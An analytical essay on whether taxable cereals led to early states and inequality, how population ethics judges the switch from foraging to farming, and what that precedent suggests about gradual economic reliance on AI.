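Childe and Diamond thought that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and that this surplus fed rulers, soldiers and craftsmen. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that taxation came before any surplus. In their view, population growth would have used up any extra food, but storable grain let an elite take food even from farmers who had none to spare.

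Suppose, as an invented example, that each farmer needs one unit of food a year and produces 2 − N/1,000 units, where N is the number of farmers. With 1,000 farmers, each produces exactly what they need. A ruler then takes 20% of every harvest.

| | Farmers | Output per farmer | Food each farmer keeps | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| First year of the tax | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 200 |
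| After numbers fall | 750 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 188 |

At first the tax leaves the farmers hungry. Once hunger has reduced their numbers, each has more land and produces more, and the ruler can feed about 188 people who grow no food. The remaining farmers eat as well as their ancestors did. In this simple model, the lasting effect of the tax is fewer farmers, so skeletons from a long-established state might show no sign of it.

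Mayshar and colleagues also offer a formal model in which farmers choose between cereals, which rulers can tax and bandits can steal, and tubers, which nobody can take. If the tax is 20%, farmers gain by growing cereals only where they yield at least 25% more than tubers. In the model, a state can exist only where the advantage of cereals is large enough for the tax to cover the cost of deterring bandits.

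Farmers in this model are better off with a ruler than with bandits. That result depends on assuming that the ruler keeps to a promised tax rate and stops all theft. Early kings may have done neither. Mayshar and colleagues also give no statistical evidence on how common bandits were.

### Comparing cereals with roots and tubers

To test the theory, Mayshar and colleagues used a database of more than 1,200 societies, most of which anthropologists described in the 19th and early 20th centuries. The database ranks political organisation on five levels, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Societies that grew mainly cereals ranked 0.7 levels higher on average.

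The link between cereals and political hierarchy could exist because states made people grow cereals. To test this, the researchers used climate to estimate how much better cereals than tubers would grow in each place, and compared societies using only the crop differences that climate predicts. They estimated that growing cereals raised a society by about 1.2 levels of hierarchy, roughly the step from a large chiefdom to a state. They then looked for the same pattern in other periods.

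| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Territories of modern countries in AD 450 | Where only cereals had wild relatives, a state index from 0 to 1 was 0.50 higher than where no crop did |
| Squares on a map of the Old World | 21% had a city founded before AD 400 where only cereals had wild relatives, and 1.3% elsewhere |
| 151 countries from AD 1000 to 1950 | The state index rose by 0.19 for each standard deviation increase in the advantage of cereals |

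The wild relatives of a crop show roughly where people could have domesticated it. The last comparison uses the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, which changed the best available crop in many places. In all these tests, land productivity had no clear positive effect once the researchers accounted for cereals.

Individual cases fit the theory too. The sweet potato reached New Guinea in the 17th century, and harvests and population grew substantially, but no state formed. In Malawi, women who live alone often prefer bitter, toxic cassava, which takes more work to prepare, because thieves leave it alone. The Incas are only a partial exception, because they made potatoes storable by freeze-drying them and also grew maize.

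In *The Origin of the State*, a replication with the same main title as the original, Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reproduced the results for the 1,200 societies almost exactly but found them fragile. When they capped the most extreme 3% of values for the advantage of cereals, the main estimate halved and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.191). The effect of cereals also lost significance in several versions of the analysis that accounted for broad climate zones. Among farming societies, those that depended more on farming had more hierarchy, whichever crop they grew. Cook and colleagues did not retest the other datasets.

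In the comparison after 1492, most of the effect appears in the 16th century, but Mayshar and colleagues note that Europe and Africa adopted American crops mainly in the 17th. European conquest is an obvious alternative explanation for the earlier changes. When the researchers exclude colonies, the estimate shrinks by about a third but remains significant. The result also holds when they exclude the years from 1500 to 1750.

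Even a solid link between cereals and states would not prove that taxation was the reason. Shared granaries need managers, and grain is easy to trade, which gives people a reason to want laws and courts. *The Origins of States* describes research in which David Schönholzer and Pieter François reject crop type as the explanation and find that states typically emerged in rich places that people could not easily leave. Taxable grain and the difficulty of leaving are compatible explanations, because a ruler needs both a harvest worth taking and farmers who stay to grow the next one.

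In 2025 Christopher Opie and Quentin Atkinson studied the order of events by mapping the traits of societies onto a family tree of languages. They concluded that grain farming tended to come before states, that intensive farming was about as likely to result from states as to cause them, and that writing tended to arise in societies that already collected taxes. This method infers ancient changes largely from recent societies, so dated remains would be stronger evidence. *Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024) compares 32 Mesopotamian polities between 3500 and 2900 BC. Only some of them developed writing, which makes Mesopotamia a promising place to look for such evidence.

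The claim that large farming states needed a storable staple is convincing, since Mayshar and colleagues know of no such state that relied on roots and tubers alone. Their estimates of how much cereals mattered are much less certain.

### House sizes and the delay before inequality

Archaeologists can estimate inequality from house sizes, because richer households usually build larger houses. They summarise the differences with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all houses are the same size and approaches 1 when one house has nearly all the space. Five houses of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 square metres have a coefficient of 0.2. Four houses of 20 square metres and one of 120 have a coefficient of 0.4.

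Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, calculated this coefficient for 1,173 sites with 47,019 houses. In small settlements outside any larger system, it was slightly below 0.25 before farming and long afterwards. Lasting inequality typically appeared more than 1,000 years after farming became common, mainly in settlements that ranked above their neighbours. In the highest-ranked settlements, inequality grew faster after about 4,500 years.

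The researchers attribute the delay partly to the supply of land. While land is plentiful, a family gains little by owning more fields than it can work. When land becomes scarce, families with the best fields can grow richer and leave those fields to their children. Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman (2025), in *Introducing the Special Feature on housing differences and inequality*, report that both houses and storage areas were more unequal where land, rather than labour, limited production. Population growth, which farming had helped to produce, was therefore an important cause of inequality.

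Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, looked more closely at the 2,000 years before and after farming became common. They found no clear change in inequality, even after people began to use animals for ploughing and transport. The title overstates this result, because typical coefficients of 0.2 to 0.3 indicate modest inequality, and the estimate for all regions together pointed weakly towards a rise. In some regions the samples were too small to rule out a real change.

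House sizes sometimes agree well with written evidence. On the Greek island of Delos, the coefficient is 0.54 for house sizes and 0.51 for wealth estimated from inscriptions. But slaves who slept in their owner's house would not show up in the figures. Other remains, including unequal burials in the Jordan Valley from more than 10,000 years ago, suggest some differences in status much earlier. In *The economics of early inequality*, Dow and Reed (2023) think that inequality first arose between places, when settled foragers kept outsiders away from the richest land. So the long delay applies to marked differences in wealth within a settlement, and some kinds of inequality are older than farming.

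Inequality can also grow without the poor becoming poorer. Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues found that typical houses in Asia grew larger over the long run, while differences in house size widened. The houses may have grown because the economy produced more, or because more people lived in each household.

According to Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman, fortified settlements from more than 6,000 years ago were no more unequal than unfortified ones, and perhaps slightly less so. Later fortified settlements were more unequal, especially in western Asia. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* attributes this reversal to a change in the purpose of walls, from protecting the whole community to mainly protecting property. If this is right, Scott's account of walls could apply only to the later ones.

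### Large settlements with little sign of rulers

In *The Dawn of Everything*, the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow (2021) reject the idea that farming set people on a fixed path towards kings and states. They argue that people tried many political arrangements both before and after they farmed, and sometimes abandoned hierarchy after living under it. Taylor (2021) introduces an interview with Wengrow, *No, Large-Scale Societies Don’t Need Massive Inequalities*, by summarising the usual story, in which people lived in small, equal bands until farming and have become less equal ever since.

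Part of their case is that farming started slowly. According to Science News' *‘The Dawn of Everything’ rewrites 40,000 years of human history*, they argue that people in the Fertile Crescent farmed on and off for some 3,000 years and were in no hurry to treat land as private property. This is compatible with some models of early farming that require private harvests, because a family can own its crop without owning the field.

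Large numbers of people could also work together without farming, and perhaps without permanent rulers. At Poverty Point in Louisiana, foragers built enormous earthworks in the second millennium BC, and there is no clear sign that they had a state.

The main evidence from farming societies is large settlements without obvious palaces or royal tombs. The biggest Trypillia sites in Ukraine, from around 4000 BC, had well over a thousand houses arranged in rings. Mohenjo-daro, in the Indus valley, was a planned city with good drains but no building that archaeologists can confidently call a palace. At Teotihuacan in Mexico, many ordinary residents lived in substantial apartment compounds.

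House sizes partly support this view. Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman describe the Trypillia settlements as relatively equal and attribute this to plentiful land. Land was scarce around Teotihuacan and Mohenjo-daro, yet inequality in house size there was moderate to fairly low, perhaps because power was more widely shared. Across the project's sites, house sizes were more unequal under autocratic governments, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The Field Museum (2025) concludes that inequality was not inevitable.

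A society with similar houses could still have had rulers. A priest or war leader could have had great power and an ordinary home, and archaeologists may have missed or misread the buildings where rulers lived. Differences in housing at Teotihuacan were moderate, but the city also had huge pyramids, one with sacrificial victims buried beneath it, so some people there had the power to kill at least some others.

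Some regions stayed fairly equal for thousands of years. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* reports average coefficients of 0.210 for earlier sites and 0.202 for later ones, although the data have a gap of nearly 2,000 years. But small independent settlements disappear from Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues' worldwide sample about 6,500 years after farming became common, as larger societies disrupted or absorbed them. Graeber and Wengrow are right that farming did not determine how any one community governed itself, but their examples are weaker evidence that equal communities could hold out indefinitely against states.

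### Losses from farming and losses from rulers

Kings and tax collectors probably did not cause harm that appears in farming villages long before states. Çatalhöyük is a good test because each household there stored its own grain and archaeologists have found little sign of rulers. Almost everyone still had enamel defects, and bone infection was common. Frequent childhood illness, infections from waste and animals, closely spaced births and long hours of grinding came mainly from farming and settled life. A fairer government could have reduced these problems with cleaner water or shared work, but it would have had no vaccines or antibiotics.

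The people who controlled the harvest were responsible for taxes, conscription, slavery and confinement. Farming made these harms possible on a large scale, since a ruler could not easily have fed an army from scattered wild food. But people farmed for thousands of years without states, so farming did not make these harms inevitable. Responsibility for violence is harder to assign. Many people at Çatalhöyük, which predates the first states, had healed head wounds, so rulers did not introduce violence, but they could organise it on a larger scale.

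Other harms resulted from farming combined with later political change. Measles depended on cities, which relied on taxes or trade for food. Population growth caused land shortages, but who went hungry depended on ownership and inheritance laws. In China, women became shorter long after farming began, when states already ruled parts of the country. That timing suggests that unequal treatment may have mattered more than the crops, though a change in diet could also explain the decline.

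Skeletal evidence gives little support to the idea that states made physical health much worse everywhere. Shimakura found high rates of skeletal damage in Iraq's Hamrin Basin, but these rates hardly changed as several empires rose and fell. But the samples are small, and the tax example shows why survivors might look no worse. Most of what a captive or a conscript lost would also leave no trace in bone.

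Nearly all early farmers therefore suffered the physical harms of farming, but the political harms came later and depended on where people lived. Scott thinks much of the world's population remained out of tax collectors' reach until about AD 1600. For those who did live under early states, the loss of freedom may have been worse than anything farming had done to their health, but the two cannot be measured on the same scale.

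## Whether the change was good under total and average views of welfare

Farming allowed far more people to live, and many of them probably lived worse than foragers had. Whether the change was good depends on how well both groups lived and on whether extra lives make the world better. Philosophers call the study of the second question population ethics.

### How good forager lives were

The clearest hardship of forager life is the death of children. Gurven and Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, studied deaths among present-day foragers and among peoples who both forage and grow crops, nearly all with little or no modern medicine. The table compares these groups' averages with those of Sweden in the 1750s.

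| | Children who reach 15 | 15-year-olds who reach 45 | Further years expected at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 57% | 64% | 20.7 |
| Foragers who also farm | 64% | 61% | 19.8 |
| Sweden, 1751–59 | 60% | 72% | 20.0 |

Forager women had 5.7 births on average, and a typical mother would lose two or three of her children before they turned 15. Life expectancy at birth in the forager groups ranged from 21 to 37 years, mainly because so many children died. People who survived childhood often lived much longer, and the most common age at death for adults was about 72.

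Peoples who farmed as well as foraged lost slightly fewer children than foragers did. *Human uniqueness?* reports that death rates in small-scale societies are lower among non-foragers at almost every age. These findings are a reason to doubt that farming must shorten lives, but weak evidence about the Neolithic. The share of children who reached 15 ranged from 45% to 66% among the forager groups and from 44% to 73% among those who also farmed, so the averages depend heavily on which groups researchers studied.

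Ancient foragers may also have had harder lives than modern ones. Their numbers grew much more slowly over the long run, so they must have had fewer births, more deaths or occasional disasters. Gurven and Kaplan describe a group of Nunamiut in Alaska who died out after snow trapped them for the winter without enough food.

Researchers disagree about how violent foragers were. Steven Pinker claims that at least 14% of prehistoric foragers died violently. Works in Progress' *The prehistoric psychopath* converts this to about 420 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with about 8 worldwide between 2004 and 2021. It argues that foragers normally lived together in peace. Among living groups, violence caused about 3% of deaths among the Hadza and 56% among the Ache of Paraguay before they settled. The Ache figure includes infanticide and clashes with rural Paraguayans, so it is a poor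 guide to violence in a world without farmers. But *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* suggests that the Hiwi of Venezuela, who also kill one another often, may resemble Palaeolithic people more closely than the better-known peaceful groups.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg studied 21 mobile forager societies and found no killings in three of them. Scientific American's *New Study of Foragers Undermines Claim That War Has Deep Evolutionary Roots* adds that a single society, the Tiwi of Australia, accounted for almost all the killings that involved several attackers and several victims. In his reply, *Lethal Aggression*, Bowles says he had asked a different question, about the share of all deaths that came from conflict between groups. A small band can lose a large share of its people in a few raids too small to be called a war.

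Violence gives no clear reason to rate either farming or foraging higher, because foragers fought one another and farming did not end the violence. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* reports head injuries in about 11% of 2,363 Neolithic people, roughly a third of them fatal. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* finds that people in Chile who lived mainly from the sea fought one another for some 10,000 years.

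Health and safety are only part of welfare, so some researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues surveyed 2,966 people in 19 places where most people live directly off the land or sea (*High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, 2024). Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and in four places it was above 8, as high as in the richest countries. However, these communities include farmers and herders as well as foragers.

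Foragers also report being fairly happy. In *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* (2020), Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues found that 145 Hadza scored 5.83 out of 7 on average, much higher than 156 people from a Polish town. The two groups interpreted some of the questions somewhat differently, though, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A comparison with small-scale farmers is more useful here. *Subjective well-being across the life course among non-industrialized populations* (Gurven, Buoro and colleagues, 2024) reports average satisfaction of 3.4 out of 5 among the Tsimane, who grow crops. That falls between two forager groups, the Baka at 3.8 and the Punan at 3.2. Days lost to sickness lowered satisfaction more consistently than anything else the researchers measured, so if farming made people ill more often, it probably made them less satisfied too.

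Basilico (2026), in *Gatherer ancestry associated with national happiness*, looks for the benefits of foraging in modern countries and finds that countries with more ancestry from gathering societies are happier. But this ancestry averages less than 0.05% of a country's population, too little to explain national happiness in any obvious way.

All these surveys leave out the children who died. The surveys are decent evidence that adults can live well by foraging, but not that farming made adults less satisfied.

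### Adding up welfare or averaging it

As an invented example, suppose a region could hold either five million foragers with an average welfare of 10 or fifty million farmers with an average welfare of 6. These scores measure lifetime welfare, averaged over everyone born, including children who die young. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

On the total view, a population is better when its summed welfare is higher. The foragers' total is 50 million and the farmers' is 300 million, so farming is better. On the average view, a population is better when its welfare per person is higher. The foragers average 10 and the farmers 6, so foraging is better.

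With ten times as many people, the farmers have a higher total unless welfare per person fell by 90% or more. Shorter bodies and damaged teeth don't suggest a loss that large, but nobody can measure it directly. On the average view, the number of farmers doesn't matter, so any loss of welfare per person makes farming worse.

The average view has strange consequences. It implies that if everyone alive has a welfare of 10, adding a child with a welfare of 9 is bad, even if the child is very happy and the birth harms nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a worse problem with a case he called "Hell Three". Suppose five million people have terrible lives with a welfare of −10, and fifty million more are born with lives at −8. The average rises from −10 to about −8.2, so on the average view the world has improved, although the fifty million new people would have been better off never living.

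A critical-level view is a compromise. A life adds value only if its welfare is above some level c, and it subtracts value if its welfare is below c. Each person contributes their welfare minus c. In the example, the two populations are equally good when

50(6 − c) = 5(10 − c)

which gives c = 250/45, or about 5.6.

| Critical level | Value of foragers (millions) | Value of farmers (millions) | Better population |
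|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as the total view) | 50 | 300 | Farmers |
| 5 | 25 | 50 | Farmers |
| 5.6 | 22 | 22 | Equal |
| 6 | 20 | 0 | Foragers |
| 7 | 15 | −50 | Foragers |

The turning point is close to the farmers' welfare level because farmers far outnumber foragers. With 100 farmers for every forager, the turning point would be about 5.96. The verdict therefore depends mostly on whether a typical farmer's life was above the critical level, and very little on how good foragers' lives were.

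The table also shows how much the total view depends on where zero lies. If lives that score 6 are only just worth living, every score should be 6 points lower. The farmers' total is then 0 and the foragers' is 20 million, the same result as with a critical level of 6. Satisfaction surveys cannot show where zero lies, because a person who answers 4 out of 10 may still have a life well worth living. John Q (2023), in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, rejects such sums altogether, arguing that utility is a theoretical device for comparing ways to share resources, not a number in people's heads that can be added up.

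Critical-level views also lead to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion, that adding people whose lives are worse than no life at all can be better than adding a larger number of people with fairly good lives. If c is 7, adding fifty million farmers at 6 lowers the value of the world by 50 million, while adding one million people at −5 lowers it by only 12 million.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

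The best-known objection to the total view also comes from Parfit. The total view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion (Arrhenius 2013, *Repugnant Conclusion*).

By the same reasoning, if the farmers' welfare in the example fell from 6 to 0.5, more than 100 million of them would still be better on the total view than five million foragers at 10. Population growth that uses up each gain in food pushes a society toward more people with lower welfare, but their welfare could be well above zero or below it when that growth stops.

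Philosophers have replied in several ways:

- Some accept the conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks it is not repugnant, and others argue that almost every plausible theory leads to some version of it. Anyone who agrees can keep the total view and its verdict for farming.
- Parfit later suggested that two populations with very different qualities of life are often only imprecisely comparable, so that neither is better and they are not exactly equal either. A much larger population of farmers would then not have to be better. The philosopher James Fanciullo objects that this view still implies other versions of the conclusion that are hard to accept.
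- Larry Temkin counts other values besides total welfare, such as fairness and human flourishing. Someone who agrees could prefer a small number of free and equal foragers to a large number of farmers under a king, but would need to say how much freedom and equality are worth.

Parfit also proposed the principle that an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. In the example, farming is better in the first way and foraging in the second. The principle describes the conflict well but doesn't resolve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* similarly objects that mixed theories cannot be tested until their supporters explain how to balance the different values.

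### Farmers who would never have been born

Many people think that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Jan Narveson's version is that people should favour making people happy but be neutral about creating more happy people. On such a view, the existence of extra farmers does not in itself count in farming's favour, and farming was bad only if it harmed particular people.

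It is hard to say whom farming harmed. Everyone grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if a couple conceives a month later, they have a different child. Farming changed where people lived, whom they met and how soon mothers became pregnant again. Within a few generations, almost nobody in a farming region would have existed without it. A farmer with a welfare of 6 therefore could not have been a forager with a welfare of 10.

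This is the non-identity problem. If the farmer's life was worth living, farming as a whole did not make it worse, because the alternative was no life. Three responses give different verdicts:

- David Boonin accepts that bringing such a person into existence does no wrong, provided that the life is not worse than no life at all. David Heyd goes further and denies that anyone can compare existing with never existing, even when a life is terrible. On either account, most early farmers have no complaint about farming itself.
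- Others say that something can be bad for a person without leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child in order to sell it into slavery. The child would not exist without the sale and has a life worth living, yet the couple seem to have done something terrible to it. In the same way, hunger and disease could harm farmers even though they owed their existence to farming.
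- Parfit concluded that a world can be worse without being worse for anyone. The total and average views both allow this, but they disagree about farming. Some philosophers limit the idea to replacing one person with a better-off person. That gives no clear verdict here, because even if each forager took the place of one farmer, 45 million farmers would be left over.

The non-identity problem does not apply to the many harms done to people who already existed. If a farming mother weaned her toddler early and became pregnant again, the toddler could go hungry or fall ill as a result. Jeff McMahan discusses a similar case, in which a third child would be very happy but would burden two older siblings. A child who drank water fouled by a neighbour's animals was also worse off than the same child would have been with clean water. Farmers also harmed existing foragers when they killed them or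 drove them from their land, though the non-identity problem does apply to the foragers' later descendants.

On a strict person-affecting view, whether the change was good therefore depends on a much smaller group than fifty million farmers. The first people to sow crops may have gained a little food, while displaced foragers and some older siblings lost. Nobody knows whether the gains were larger than the losses. The view also gives no weight to the possibility that millions of later farmers lived worse than foragers did, which is what most people find troubling.

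### Counting later generations

The example so far stops with farmers, but farming eventually supported cities, industry and modern medicine. Suppose 500 million people with a welfare of 12 come after the farmers. If the region had kept foraging, it would have had another five million foragers at 10. The table shows which way of life is better on each view, with the values for farming and foraging in brackets. All values except the averages are in millions.

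| View | Farmers only | Farmers and later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Farming (300 and 50) | Farming (6,300 and 100) |
| Average | Foraging (6 and 10) | Farming (11.5 and 10) |
| Critical level of 5 | Farming (50 and 25) | Farming (3,550 and 50) |
| Critical level of 7 | Foraging (−50 and 15) | Farming (2,450 and 30) |

On the average view, farming is now better, and would be with any number of later people above 100 million. But if their welfare were 10 or less, farming would not be better however many there were.

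Modern people have a large survival advantage over foragers. Death rates in early childhood were over 100 times as high among foragers as in the United States in 2002. Most of this advantage is recent. In the 1750s, after thousands of years of farming, Swedish children were only slightly more likely to reach 15 than forager children are. Average life expectancy has since risen by almost three months a year for 160 years, according to Gurven and Kaplan. It is less clear that modern adults are more satisfied, since Galbraith and colleagues found some very satisfied communities with hardly any money. The case for rating modern lives above forager lives therefore rests mainly on lower child mortality.

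On a strict person-affecting view, by contrast, farming did not make anyone alive today better off, because none of them would have existed without it. If the later farmers have no complaint about farming, people today have no reason to be grateful for it either, unless coming into existence counts as a benefit.

Prosperity counts in farming's favour only if it required farming. It probably did, because foragers could never have fed large cities or millions of factory workers. This argument supports farming as a whole, but it hardly applies to any one group that took up farming. People began farming independently in many regions, so industry would probably still have developed somewhere if one valley had kept foraging.

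The total view also counts future people, and *Population Ethics* notes that the welfare of all future generations could be so large that little else compares with it. If farming led to a long and good future, a few thousand years of hardship would weigh very little. But farming could also have shortened humanity's future by leading to more dangerous technology. With farmers at 6 and no later prosperity, each generation of farmers has six times the total welfare of a generation of foragers, so foraging would have to last six times as long as farming to match its total.

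### Whether anyone chose wrongly

An outcome can be bad even if nobody did anything wrong. In another of Parfit's cases, a community uses up its natural resources. People live slightly better for about two centuries, and then the quality of life falls sharply for their descendants. Farming may have followed a similar course, with small gains for the first farmers and losses once populations had grown. But early farmers could not have known how sowing a bit more barley would affect people a hundred generations later, whereas Parfit's community knows what will happen and could choose to conserve.

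Later prosperity may make farming good on the average view. But the first farmers could not have foreseen developments such as modern medicine, so they deserve neither credit nor blame for how farming turned out.

Farmers who killed foragers for their land and rulers who enslaved captives knew whom they were harming. These acts were wrong even if farming produced a better world on every view of welfare. A large population of farmers does not excuse them if people could have grown the same crops without killing or enslaving anyone.

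## What the farming precedent suggests about reliance on AI

Some writers think artificial intelligence (AI) could spread much as farming did. Each person or group would gain by adopting it, yet most people could end up worse off.

### Who makes the comparison

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022) cites a definition of "transformative AI" as AI that could bring about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This compares only the size of the changes. *Information Farming* (2026) likens searching for information to foraging, and getting it from generative AI to farming. Neither comparison implies that AI will make people worse off.

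Tony Lowes, an environmental campaigner, writes in the Irish Examiner's *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?* that farming increased total wealth but often left people with worse health and less autonomy. He adds that growing populations made it hard to go back. Lowes fears that AI will similarly raise profits while many workers lose out, but he thinks people can still prevent this, for example by using the gains to shorten working hours.

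Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, is more concerned with who decides. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and his historical example is the rise of agriculture. Like Diamond, he thinks that larger farming societies won fights with foragers over land, but he rejects Diamond's word "mistake" because nobody chose farming for humanity as a whole. He may put too much weight on fighting, since farming seems to have spread across much of Europe mainly because farmers had more children, though nobody chose that outcome either.

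*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that gradual reliance on AI could harm people, and that argument does not rest on the farming case. It starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures have always needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need lets people defend their interests by striking, resigning or refusing to serve.

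If AI becomes cheaper and better at more and more of this work, a firm that keeps people in their jobs will lose business to one that replaces them, and a government that leaves decisions to people will fall behind one that doesn't. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to object. This happens through many undramatic replacements, without any AI system having to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues' main text never mentions the Neolithic, but it quotes research by MacInnes and colleagues on technologies that lower well-being by favouring unequal states.

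### Small steps that each make sense

People probably took up farming by sowing a little more each year, and people can come to rely on AI just as gradually. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes how such steps could leave everyone worse off. In its model, two people work on a joint product and share the benefit. Each can do their part by hand, use AI or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort than working by hand, but the quality of AI's work falls as more people use it.

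In a simplified version with invented numbers, each part is worth 10 points and takes 4 points of effort to do by hand. With AI it takes only 1, but the value of a part done with AI falls from 10 when almost nobody uses AI to 5 when everyone does. Each person gets half the value of their own part and half the value of their partner's. Using AI on their own part gains them at least 2.5 − 1, or 1.5, compared with 5 − 4, or 1, by hand, so everybody switches. Each person's total, including their half of the partner's part, then falls from 6 to 4.

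The result depends on AI getting worse as its use grows. AI models have so far improved rapidly while their use has grown, so this particular trap remains hypothetical.

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a LessWrong post, argues that early benefits are a poor guide to later effects. Farming first brought more food, and industry first brought jobs and cheap goods, while the serious harms came later. This is a fair reason not to infer much about AI's later effects from its present usefulness, but it isn't evidence that harm will follow.

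### Pressure from groups that adopt

Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that technology "merely opens the door", while military and economic competition "forces us through". His main example is Japan, whose rulers restricted gunmaking and foreign contact for about two centuries. In 1853 Americans arrived in steamships, demonstrated their cannons and demanded trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan had a new government determined to modernise.

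The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan could refuse for so long partly because the sea protected it. Few foragers with farming neighbours had comparable protection, and few firms with competitors have it today.

However, competition does not decide everything. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, and Assadi thinks this makes those countries less competitive. But he suspects that the freedom to make such choices may not last. Competition has little time to eliminate practices that put a group at a disadvantage when technology changes quickly, but it would have more time if progress slowed.

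Lowes cites an estimate by Ireland's Department of Finance that AI could affect about 63% of the country's jobs, but those jobs need not disappear. He reports that larger firms in finance and technology are already cutting office and graduate jobs, while smaller Irish firms have adopted AI without dramatic changes in staffing.

Farming spread mainly through births, whereas AI gives firms and states an advantage by raising their output, revenue or power. This removes one limit on harm, because a farming population shrank if too many of its children died, but a company can grow while it employs fewer people and treats them worse.

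Harm from AI could be easier to notice than harm from farming. When farmers simply come to outnumber foragers, average welfare can fall without any living person becoming worse off. AI mostly changes the lives of people who already exist, and they can compare their lives before and after, and object.

### Lost skills and the way back

The best-known evidence that reliance on AI weakens skills comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

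The true drop is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The doctors may have grown used to the AI pointing things out, but the study was not a randomised trial, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The clinics were busier in the second period, so tired doctors could have missed more. The study shows a worrying change within months, but not how long it lasts or whether practice would reverse it.

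*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models how skill loss could outweigh the benefits of better AI. People choose how much effort to put in, and their skill can change over time. Better AI helps everyone at their current skill level, but it can leave more people with low skill. The table gives an invented example, in which welfare means a person's output minus the cost of their effort.

| | Welfare of low-skilled people | Welfare of high-skilled people | Share who are high-skilled | Average welfare |
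|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7.0 |
| Better AI | 6 | 11 | 10% | 6.5 |

Average welfare can fall even though it rises at both skill levels, but only if enough people stay low-skilled to cancel the direct gains. The paper does not find this pattern when AI is merely unreliable.

Lost skills are usually easier to recover than foraging was. A doctor can practise without AI or retrain, but most farming populations had grown too large to live on wild food. Skills would be much harder to recover if a whole profession stopped training beginners. Lowes worries that AI will take the entry-level jobs in which young people learn. If that lasted for a working lifetime, few people would be left to teach the old skills.

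Past investment can also make it difficult to change course. Dafoe gives the example of American cities built around cars, which are now hard to turn into dense, walkable places. But he thinks people often overstate such effects, because the technology that was adopted was usually the more practical one anyway.

### Who controls the gains

Early rulers took grain from farmers, so they needed farmers who were alive and working. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people who control advanced AI could need everyone else much less. Dafoe's 2022 chapter makes a similar point about the past two centuries. Workers and liberal institutions did well, arguably because the new industries and armies needed them, and AI could end that need.

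Kulveit and colleagues also cite Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), who consider whether AI could bring back the conditions that Malthus described. This time the competitors would be machines that can do human work and multiply quickly. People might then be unable to afford necessities and too weak to defend their property rights.

The gains need not go to governments. Assadi defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or better than people can. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AGI could give states much greater powers of surveillance and control, or weaken them relative to private groups that use it. Both are forecasts, but either change could threaten individual freedom.

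Good institutions might prevent such outcomes. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that democracies could manage AI's wealth as Norway has managed its oil. Another commenter objects that Norway escaped the usual problems of oil states because oil is a much smaller part of its economy than of theirs. That objection would be strong if AI did most of the work in an economy.

### Whether AI would lower welfare

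Falling welfare is the weakest part of the analogy. The evidence described here, which covers skills, jobs and models of what could happen, does not show that AI has lowered average welfare. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI could greatly increase welfare through higher productivity, lower costs and faster innovation, if societies help people adjust. Dafoe reports that economists overwhelmingly expect AI to create enough wealth to make everyone better off, though some people may not get a share.

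Population growth is much less likely to use up the gains from AI than those from farming, since people with more schooling and paid work now tend to have fewer children. This objection doesn't apply to Korinek and Stiglitz's scenario, in which people compete with machines rather than with a growing number of other people.

Some technologies have helped people almost immediately. The LessWrong post gives vaccines and modern sanitation as examples. It contrasts them with technologies that change production or coordination, which tend to benefit powerful people first. AI could belong to both groups, since the same system might help develop a medicine and replace an office worker.

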